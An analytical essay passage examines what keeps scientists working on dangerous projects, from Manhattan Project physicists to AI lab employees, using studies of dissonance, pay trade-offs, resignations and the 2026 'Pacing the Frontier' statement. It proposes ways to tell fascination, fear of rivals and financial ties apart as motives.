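The replication team had modelled its design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people in each group and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. If the effect were really that large, the average person who felt free would have changed more than about 99 per cent of the comparison group did. With two groups of ten, a difference must reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so experiments of that size can report a success only when the measured effect is large, even if the real one is small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, only three of which averaged more than 50 people per group.

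Defenders of the theory replied that participants given an instruction had still felt moderately free, perhaps because modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary, so both groups might have felt dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues took this seriously and agreed that one failed replication could not disprove the theory. But they pointed out that in nine earlier studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and researchers had still counted those results as support for it. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the dispute, draws on research about military conscription and fraternity hazing, both of which demand far more of people than writing an essay does.

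The surviving finding is that people who argue for a position tend to move towards it, whether or not they felt free to refuse. They may simply have been persuaded by the arguments they had to think of. A weapons designer who keeps explaining deterrence to relatives and visitors could persuade himself in the same way, without ever feeling guilty. This explanation also fits Sakharov better than the original theory, because it does not require him to have chosen the work. But the experimenters measured opinions soon after people had written a short essay, whereas a designer's belief in deterrence might have to last twenty years.

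People may also forget that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, who asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later the students discussed busing in small groups. In each group, an accomplice of the researchers argued persistently against the view the others shared. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up against it. When the researchers asked what they had originally thought, and warned that they would check the answers, these students on average remembered having opposed it.

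A designer who had learned to believe in deterrence at Livermore could similarly, and sincerely, remember having gone there to deter the Soviet Union. A scientist who turned against the bomb after 1945 might underestimate how much he had once feared the Germans. We should therefore give more credit to memories that conflict with the speaker's current beliefs, such as Herbert York's memory that the Cold War helped draw him to the hydrogen bomb.

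### Reasons an audience will accept

In *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that language helps people coordinate what they do, and that we should study it that way rather than as an expression of something private that came before it. He described motives as what people claim for themselves and attribute to others, with each type of situation having its own accepted set. He thought it was a mistake to treat a stated reason as a report about the mind that may or may not be accurate, as psychologists usually do.

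Mills also thought that people choose which motive to state partly to influence others. Perlman complains in *The Incoherence of the Intellectual* that Mills later turned this idea into something like advice for a public relations man.

If Mills was right, scientists with different reasons for working on a weapon should all cite the enemy as their reason in wartime, and their stated reasons should change when their audience does. Norris Bradbury, for instance, appealed to both the fun of the work and the country's bargaining position when he wanted his staff to stay in October 1945. Over meals, the German physicists at Farm Hall worked out an explanation they could give other people, which is close to what Mills described.

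But scientists who really had joined because of the enemy would have said the same thing. To tell the two groups apart, we would need to compare what each scientist said to different audiences at about the same time. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) concludes that sociologists studied how people talk about motives but never did the research on vocabularies that Mills had proposed.

An acceptable reason may also be a real motive, not just an excuse. Suppose a physicist in 1943 is fascinated by the bomb but would not move his family to the desert without a reason he could give his wife, his university and himself. The German threat gives him that reason. He would stay at home without it, so the threat is part of his motive even if he is never particularly frightened.

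This physicist needed only a respectable reason to work on the bomb, so when Germany surrendered, he could accept the war with Japan or the coming of the United Nations as a new one. Someone who had joined out of fear of a German bomb would have had no particular reason to accept either. Most people at Los Alamos carried on easily, as we would expect if many of them were like this physicist, though scientists who wanted above all to end the war would have carried on too.

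### What scientists give up for interesting work

Job offers are useful evidence of motive because a scientist who turns down a higher salary makes a real sacrifice. In most data, though, the best scientists get both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide the pay they give up for that freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He studied biologists finishing postdoctoral research, many of whom had several offers, and found that firms that let their scientists publish offered 25 per cent less on average.

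An example with invented numbers shows why he needed to compare offers made to the same person. One biologist can earn $100,000 at a firm that forbids publishing or $75,000 at one that allows it. A second, less sought-after biologist has the same choice, but at $70,000 or $52,500. The first takes the job that allows publishing and the second takes the one that forbids it. A researcher who saw only the jobs they accepted would conclude that scientists who may publish earn $5,000 more, although each biologist would earn 25 per cent less in a job that allowed it.

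The 25 per cent figure comes from a working paper. Stern reported a negative relationship between wages and science in the abstract of the published version, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, but gave no percentage there. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same scientist. The figure is also an average, and some scientists may value publishing highly while others would give up nothing for it. Later researchers have tried to measure these differences by asking scientists how much extra pay they would need to give up publishing in an otherwise identical job.

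Scientists may accept less money for jobs that let them publish because they love research, or because publications will help them get better jobs later. The discount in pay may therefore reflect fascination, career ambition or both, and these are two of the hardest motives to separate in weapons laboratories.

If scientists value publishing, a weapons laboratory that forbids it for secrecy has to compensate them with higher pay, better equipment, security or a sense of purpose. Several people who knew the American weapons laboratories mentioned good pay, which suggests that the technical problems alone would not have attracted enough staff at lower pay. This is only weak evidence against fascination as a motive, since recruits did not yet know what the secret problems were.

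During the war, pay was an even poorer guide to motive. A young physicist who accepted a modest salary at Los Alamos might have given up money because the problem interested him or because he wanted to help beat Hitler, but he might also have wanted to avoid the infantry.

Pay may show why people take a job, but not which motives make them good at it. Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, examined data on more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates to see how their motives related to their innovative performance in firms. In a working paper two years earlier, they had used a broader sample of over 11,000. The survey asked people how important they considered eight features of a job, including salary, security, intellectual challenge and contribution to society.

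R&D World's *Want Innovation?* reports that people who valued intellectual challenge, independence and income highly had applied for the most patents. Output peaked at about 60 hours of work a week, but longer hours did not explain why those who valued challenge or independence did better. Sauermann suggested that a desire for challenge might lead people to choose more promising projects or make them more curious. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Motivated to innovate* reports that people who cared about job security tended to have fewer patent applications than expected.

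These are correlations, and the influence could run the other way. An engineer who is good at inventing may get more interesting work and come to value it more. Patent applications are also a crude measure of originality, and some firms apply for many more than others.

If the relationship does hold in weapons laboratories, a laboratory that promotes its most inventive people will tend to be led by people who love a challenge. Leaders are also more likely than others to write memoirs or give interviews, so their accounts would make the staff as a whole seem more fascinated by the work than it was.

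Neither Stern nor Sauermann and Cohen tested whether scientists care more about a project's purpose or how interesting it is. Contribution to society was one of the eight features in the survey, but beating a dangerous rival was not. A better test would offer scientists pairs of imaginary jobs that differed in pay, technical interest and how close a rival was to the same result. Suppose that, on average, they wanted $10,000 more to take a job if there was no rival, and $30,000 more if the problem was dull. Interesting work would be worth three times as much to them as having a rival to beat. Their answers would still be hypothetical, and some people might exaggerate how much they cared about the rival because it sounds better.

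A further experiment could test whether the work makes people believe in the threat. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of engineers to a competitive project, give everyone the same information about the rival team, and pay them for accurate estimates of its progress. If the engineers on the project overestimated the rival's progress more than the others did, the work would have produced some of their belief in the threat. Random assignment would rule out the possibility that people who feared the rival most were keener to join. Gusterson's interviews at Livermore and Sakharov's memoirs cannot rule this out.

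## What AI researchers say and do

AI researchers are explaining their work while they are still doing it, before anyone knows how it will turn out. In that respect, their statements are better evidence than the interviews Manhattan Project scientists gave in the 1980s. But many AI researchers own shares in the companies they talk about, and some who have resigned want others to resign too.

### Hinton's answers

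Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, worked at Google from 2013 to 2023. When people asked how he could work on technology that might be dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about what is "technically sweet". He no longer does, according to a New York Times article quoted by the blogger ayjay.

The remark suited Hinton better than Oppenheimer, because Hinton really was explaining why he did the work. It was also unheroic, which makes it more believable. But admitting to curiosity is easy while the danger seems remote. Hinton may have stopped making the remark because it no longer described him, or because it sounded much worse once he took the danger seriously.

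When Hinton left Google, he told the same newspaper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Fortune (2023) reprinted the comment. Stanislaw Ulam had used much the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. The argument resembles the threat explanation, but it requires only that refusing be pointless, not that the other person would do more harm. It could comfort a scientist whatever his motive.

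Two years later, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2025), Hinton said that short-term profit drives the owners of AI companies, while researchers work on whatever problems make them curious, such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos. He said that researchers do not start by asking what the future of humanity will be.

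Hinton knew the field for decades, so he is a good source on how researchers thought when computers still struggled to recognise a photograph. He is a less reliable source on the leading laboratories of 2026, where many staff talk about the future of humanity, often in alarming terms. But people can worry about the outcome and still work out of curiosity, so their worry doesn't refute his account of what motivates them.

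### Less careful rivals

Samuel Marks leads research at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. In September 2026 he wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing "less responsible" competitors. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces his statement.

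Marks still worked for Anthropic, so mentioning money was awkward for him, which makes that part of his answer more credible. But he was describing developers in general, and an outsider could have guessed both reasons. He gave another reason for himself, that he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely.

If every competitor closed tomorrow, an engineer who trained models only to stay ahead of them would have no reason to continue. Marks would still have a reason as long as Anthropic kept building more capable systems, because the danger he works against comes partly from his own employer. The same may be true of his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for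 systems far more capable than people.

Shaya Zarkesh, who ran a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, resigned in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he explains that people who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so find it easier to justify compromises on safety. He recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable.

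If one belief can justify each of these policies, it looks rather like a justification added afterward. A defender of Anthropic can reply that its competitors were also moving, and that a company responding to a real rival ought to change its policy when the rival speeds up. Zarkesh also credits the company with making some sacrifices for caution. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the letter, reports him as mentioning that Anthropic brought in outside evaluators and delayed training its next model.

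The same summary gives an example of how the work can sustain the fear. When OpenAI published data about its training runs, people at Anthropic tended to see this as a competitive tactic rather than a sincere attempt to cooperate. Zarkesh thinks this was partly because, if OpenAI were sincere, they would have had to ask whether their own racing did any good. He noticed how much this bias had shaped his judgment only after he left, because the clever, well-meaning people around him shared it.

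This resembles what Hugh Gusterson found at Livermore, where designers learned to believe in deterrence from one another. But Zarkesh then spent three months talking to employees of other laboratories, AI safety advocates and journalists, and was surprised by how much his views shifted. He may have picked up their views the same way he had picked up his colleagues'.

Managers also benefit if staff believe that competitors are worse. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about careers and global risks, argues that AI companies are scared their employees will conclude that they work for "the bad guys", because this would make it harder to hire and keep people (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). A manager could encourage staff to think competitors are worse for that reason and still sincerely believe it.

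### Companies and countries

People in AI who talk about a race may mean one against other companies or against another country. Marks was talking about other developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States, as the programmer Simon Willison reports on his blog. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thinks American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China is a much larger danger.

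If Congress passed a law that slowed every American laboratory equally, a researcher who feared only careless American companies should welcome it, but one who feared China should oppose it unless China accepted similar limits. President Trump has argued against any slowdown on the grounds that American laboratories must race ahead or lose to China, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026).

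AI researchers have an unusually large number of rivals to fear. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in July, told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should both slow down more on their own. But he also asked how long it would take Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek or Elon Musk's company to replace them if both stopped altogether. He may well be right that others would take their place. With so many rivals, the failure of any one would not test whether fear of rivals keeps researchers at work, the way Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb did in 1944.

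Anthropic's researchers may be strengthening some of the rivals they fear. Zarkesh argues that the company's advances speed up Chinese AI through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and push OpenAI and Google to race harder.

### Money and loyalty

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within a week.

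The employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, but they also had money at stake. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Comparing employees who had shares to sell with recent recruits who had none could help separate the two motives. If loyalty was the reason, both groups should have signed at similar rates. But similar rates could also reflect social pressure, because about nine in ten employees signed, and it takes some courage to refuse once most of your colleagues have signed.

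The employees proposed to continue the same work with the same people at Microsoft, a much larger company, rather than stop. That is consistent with loyalty, friendship, fascination and financial interest. Fear of less careful developers explains it less well, because someone with that fear would first have wanted to know how careful Microsoft would be.

In 2025 Meta tried to hire researchers from its competitors, with offers reportedly worth more than $100 million in some cases. In June, Altman said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta soon afterwards, including Shengjia Zhao, who became Meta's chief scientist. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputed, but joined Meta a few months later.

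Refusing a large offer is weaker evidence of principle than it appears. A researcher who holds $40 million of shares in her present company and thinks they will triple would expect to lose money by giving them up for $100 million. Scott Stern's comparison of job offers to biologists worked because he knew what else each person could have earned. To do the same for AI researchers, we would need to know what shares they already held and what they expected those shares to be worth.

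### Who resigned in 2026, and why

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He resigned in September and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves.

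He gave up money to say this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, so he kept some financial interest in the industry's success. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which meant giving up the technical problem as well as the salary.

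Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the company to face pressure to do so. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead. He is one of the few insiders to call the fear of rivals exaggerated, though he did so after deciding to leave, when it was easier to admit.

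Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February. In his letter, quoted by Global News, he wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He also felt called to writing and wanted to study poetry, so AI was one of several reasons he left.

The people who explained why they left Google DeepMind objected to military work. Turner left after Google signed a Pentagon deal that, in his view, had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Before leaving, he organised a petition signed by more than 250 employees and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer,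 resigned in October over the company's military work.

Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind, worked on helping electricity grids route power more efficiently, which had little to do with racing a rival. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) recounts that she considered not returning from maternity leave. Then a colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds put her in touch with a union campaign inside the company. She went back for another year to organise, and resigned when she decided that petitions were not enough. She stayed that year to oppose her employer, so the fact that she stayed would have been a misleading guide to her motives. Andrei Sakharov had stayed in weapons work partly for a similar reason.

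Joseph Rotblat said he left because a rival had disappeared, but nobody in this group left for that reason. Coxon and Zarkesh left while the race was speeding up, because they thought the race made the work too dangerous or no longer believed that it excused the work. Turner, Kirsch and Liguori left over what governments might do with the technology. These resignations show that the threat from rivals was not enough to keep everyone at work, but not how many of the people who remained would leave if that threat faded.

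People who publish their reasons for leaving are also an unusual group. Liguori said that she was in principle forbidden to criticise Google for the rest of her life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes the clause, which appears in some British contracts. A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who left. Google has removed the lifelong ban for new recruits, but existing contracts still contain it. Others may have left for the same reasons but kept quiet because of the clause.

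### Refusing military work

American AI professionals were less hostile to defence work in 2020 than the protests at Google suggested. That year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of 160 of them. Most were positive or neutral about projects funded by the Department of Defense, and more were willing to work on one if it had a humanitarian purpose. The sample was small and the questions were hypothetical. The survey also predates ChatGPT, the war in Gaza and the Pentagon's recent contracts with AI companies, so it is a poor guide to opinion now.

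In a more recent dispute at DeepMind's London office, two unions asked a British government body on 12 November 2026 to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 people would qualify for membership. By 1 December the staff were preparing to vote, and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) says the union would represent 1,200 people.

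The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armies automate killing. Concern about Israel's use of Google's technology in Gaza prompted much of the campaign, but one member told Steinhorn they had joined because AI helps authoritarian governments in general, including that of the United States. An engineer with a right to refuse could turn down one project without losing salary, shares or colleagues. If many engineers used the right, we would learn that they had tolerated such projects mainly to avoid those losses. We would learn less from a vote for the union, since people also join unions for ordinary workplace reasons.

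### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the systems. It also says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier.

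A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Only a small share of the labs' employees signed the letter. Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, in a count reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He took the staff totals from LinkedIn, and they cover all kinds of employees, so the share of researchers who signed could be quite different. Many senior people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

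Signing carried little risk for most signatories. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. Still, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some evidently thought it was risky.

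The request was also modest. As thezvi points out, the signers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, so people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed. A researcher who keeps working only because rivals would carry on without her should want these preparations. One who loves the problem can sign and keep working on it, and one who stays for the shares can express a worry without losing them.

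Seventy signatories left comments, and they wrote more about their fears than about why they have their jobs. About 20 mentioned a race or competitive pressure. Swante Scholz, at Google, worried that the company was contributing to the race. Only three mentioned China, and two of those hoped for cooperation with it. If fear of China were the main reason these people kept working, more of them would probably have mentioned it, though people with that fear might have been less likely to sign.

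Hardly anyone wrote about enjoying the work or being well paid, though people would be unlikely to admit to either in a public petition about catastrophe. The closest example is a remark by Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi. Penington said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". He seems to have enjoyed looking for them and become uneasy about finding them, while he stayed in the job.

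Coxon, Kirsch and Liguori all signed the statement and had resigned by the end of October. Two of the three left over military work, which the statement does not mention. So a signature does not show that a person was content to stay, and no one could have predicted from the signatures why these three would leave.

### Telling the motives apart

Better evidence would come from events that change one of the reasons for staying and leave the others roughly as they were.

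| Event | Stays because of rivals | Stays because of the problem | Stays because of exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading laboratories accept a pause that outsiders can verify | Welcomes it and stops | Regrets it, or looks for another hard problem | Accepts it if the pay continues |
| Shares become easy to sell | Stays | Stays | Sells and leaves |
| AI takes over the interesting research | Stays while rivals are dangerous | Loses interest | Stays while the pay continues |
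| The employer offers dull but important safety work | Takes it if it helps against rivals | Declines | Takes it if the pay is the same |

Anthropic's employees may soon be able to sell their shares, because the company has issued a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Those who stay after selling would be the most informative about motives, since money could no longer be what kept them. Departures would be harder to interpret, because someone who has just become rich can afford to leave for any reason, including boredom or a troubled conscience.

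The third has already begun. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the statement that a year earlier he had written his own code, with suggestions from Claude, the company's AI model. Now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. If technical fascination depends on solving the puzzle oneself, researchers like him should be losing it. But Herbert York enjoyed setting up a laboratory as well as doing physics, and some researchers may find directing a machine that makes discoveries quickly just as absorbing.

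A verified pause would most closely resemble the events of 1944, but nobody has agreed to one. Researchers could still say in advance what they would do, as Hans Bethe did before he returned to work on the hydrogen bomb. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests a way to make such statements effective. If OpenAI's managers insisted on building a risky design because Anthropic would otherwise build it first, organised staff at OpenAI could ask Anthropic's staff to strike if their company tried to build it.

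Someone who was working on the design only because of the rival should accept that arrangement if she trusted the other side to keep to it. A colleague who still refused would have to give another reason. Researchers have unusual power to make such a bargain because, according to the essay, a good researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars to a company. But the proposal covers only laboratories whose staff can organise and talk to each other, so it would do little to reassure people who were mainly afraid of China.

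### Whose reasons are missing

About 98 per cent of the people on the first list of signatories worked for four American companies. Researchers at Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek appear in this evidence only as the people some Americans fear. They might say they work on AI because they are racing the United States, because the problems are interesting, or because the job is good, and some might have little choice about what they say.

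Chinese researchers' motives matter to the American argument. If they work mainly because they fear American laboratories, an agreement that slowed both sides would weaken their reason to hurry too. But if they work because the problem interests them or for national prestige, an American slowdown might change little. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, hopes the first is true. He wrote in his comment that coordination will become possible once people in China and the United States see that those in the other country also want to slow down.

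Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American researchers can measure their rivals' progress far better than Arthur Compton could measure Germany's in 1942. But they still can't tell what Chinese researchers would do if the Americans stopped.

The evidence also leaves out most American AI researchers. As thezvi noted, Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent from the signatories, and well over 90% of employees at the other leading companies did not sign. Some of them may think the danger is exaggerated, and others may have been too busy to read the statement. The evidence also misses anyone who turned down a job at one of these laboratories for the reasons Coxon gave, because they had no resignation to announce.

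## What would hold AI researchers in a secret project

Nobody has shown that a secret project to build frontier AI exists, and no AI researcher appears to have publicly explained why they work in one. The reasons researchers would stay in such a project have to be inferred, mostly from what AI companies already hide and from how General Groves and Oppenheimer ran the Manhattan Project.

### The nearest cases today

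The closest current case to a secret AI project is a model that a company uses but does not release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described debates over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all. Staff at both companies evidently still talk to reporters, so neither company is a secret project. But if the companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would know much less about what the staff were building.

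The American military already runs commercial models on classified networks. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes, which became the basis of the tools now on those networks. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised to provide security-cleared engineers and safety researchers, and argued that the military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it too. That was the company's reason for signing, but an engineer may have taken the posting for quite different reasons.

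American officials have compared another programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and that universities lead 168 of them. But the programme is public, so the number of applications doesn't show who would accept secret work.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the builders' reasons and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The two cases also differ in a way that matters for motives. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the American government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it, whereas companies built today's AI. A government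 that wanted a secret project now might well take over part of an existing company. Many researchers would then join by not resigning when the rules changed, and their reasons for being there would predate the project.

### Credit and access

Researchers in a secret project usually can't publish, and people outside don't know what they have achieved. Leading British physicists in the 1930s found the idea of secrecy entirely alien when Leo Szilard proposed it for chain-reaction research, but in 1940 an American committee persuaded most scientists to withhold papers on sensitive subjects such as uranium fission. Priscilla McMillan, who wrote a book about Oppenheimer, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in 2013 that the scientists at Los Alamos might never have published their work or received any career credit for it. But the bombing of Hiroshima made many of them famous within days. A secret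 AI project might succeed and stay secret, so its staff couldn't count on that recognition.

AI researchers would give up less by joining a secret project than they would have ten years ago, because companies already guard the designs of their models. Anthropic recently gave staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. But it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Someone who designs models at a leading company has already lost much of the freedom to publish that the biologists Scott Stern studied accepted lower pay to keep. But recruiters still know her name and roughly what she is good at.

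A project can also keep a model secret but publish the model's results. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. Many mathematicians would accept a lot of secrecy to use such a model. This arrangement lets the people who use the model receive credit, but not the people who build it.

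Secrecy does not guarantee better tools, however. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, an unclassified office platform that does not let users build agents. Researchers building a frontier model would have far better access. Still, a secret project could have the best model in the world but restrict its use so heavily that staff enjoyed their work less than before.

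### Compartmentalisation and curiosity

Compartmentalisation is the rule that managers tell each worker only what the task requires. American uranium research came under it in June 1940, two years before Groves took charge. Many histories portray Groves as a small-minded army bureaucrat. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports that the historian Stanley Goldberg challenged this picture. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) argues that the general knew the scientists were crucial but saw their work as only one of many critical components. Groves wrote in his memoirs that compartmentalisation made people stick to their own jobs, and that the project did not exist to satisfy their curiosity.

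The rule also limits which motives a worker can have. Most of the Manhattan Project's workforce didn't know what they were building, so they couldn't be fascinated by it or afraid that a rival would build it first. Most AI engineers would guess what they were building, because they know the field, but they might not know how well the model worked or what the government meant to do with it.

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer partly defeated the rule. According to McMillan, he held a colloquium every Tuesday where anyone with a white badge could hear about work from anywhere in the laboratory. In return, Groves got an isolated site that staff could seldom leave, even for a day in Santa Fe. McMillan thought Oppenheimer ran the laboratory so as to keep everybody there, including the difficult Edward Teller. She could name only one person who left early, the Swiss physicist Felix Bloch, though she overlooked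 Joseph Rotblat.

The colloquia let a physicist see how his own calculation fitted into the whole bomb, which should have kept a curious man interested. They also gave him friends in other groups and a regular reminder of what they were all working for. It is therefore hard to attribute the colloquia's effect on whether scientists stayed to any one motive, especially as the war and the isolation also kept people there. Openness was also dangerous, because one of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy.

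OpenAI has been even more open internally than Los Alamos. Anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The company says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. In August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In October federal agents arrested one of its engineers, whom they accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

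If OpenAI restricted what its researchers could see, without changing their pay, their response could be a useful test of what keeps them there. Many of those who work there out of curiosity would probably leave soon afterwards. But researchers who fear China might also object if the new rules slowed the work, which would make the departures harder to interpret. Or they might welcome the rules for making the company harder to spy on.

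### Friends and the law

Isolation probably strengthens friendships. McMillan said that the families at Los Alamos had to befriend and support one another, and that this was perhaps one reason veterans remembered the place so fondly all their lives. Secrecy could have a similar effect on AI researchers even if they don't live somewhere remote. If they aren't allowed to discuss their work at home, only their colleagues will understand how they spend their days. Someone who left would lose her friends and the only people she could legally talk to about whether she had been right to leave.

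Employees of AI companies already risk their jobs if they discuss secret work with outsiders. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's security officers asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about its model designs, and fired them a week later. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns about safety. Korbak has a stake in the dispute, but fear would be a natural reaction whichever side was right.

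In a state project the same conversation could lead to prosecution. A researcher could also lose her security clearance, and with it every other job that required one. Oppenheimer could manage after losing his because he was famous and had a post in Princeton, but a 28-year-old whose work had all been secret would find that much harder.

### Who tells the staff about the rival

The managers of a secret project can influence the threat motive directly, because they decide what the staff hear about the enemy. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, wrote in a comment beneath Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit news of Germany's failure to keep the scientists working. Norris cited no document for this. He also said it was unclear how soon and how widely the scientists had found out, and thought Samuel Goudsmit had probably told people when he got back from Europe.

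Groves had a reason to keep quiet, and Rotblat seems to have learned the news another way. In a 1996 article quoted beneath the same post, Rotblat said that James Chadwick had told him of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb. A few days later, Rotblat told Chadwick he wanted to leave. A physicist without a well-placed friend might have gone on worrying about Germany for months.

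Withholding good news about a rival misleads only researchers who don't suspect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 50 per cent chance that a foreign rival is racing. Every three months, intelligence officers write a report, which is reassuring 20 per cent of the time if the rival is racing and 70 per cent of the time if it isn't. If she reads a reassuring report, she should lower her estimate to about 22 per cent. Now suppose that managers pass on only the alarming reports. If she knows this and hears nothing, she can infer that the report was reassuring and should still lower her estimate to about 22 per cent. If she thinks nobody has written a report, she stays at 50.

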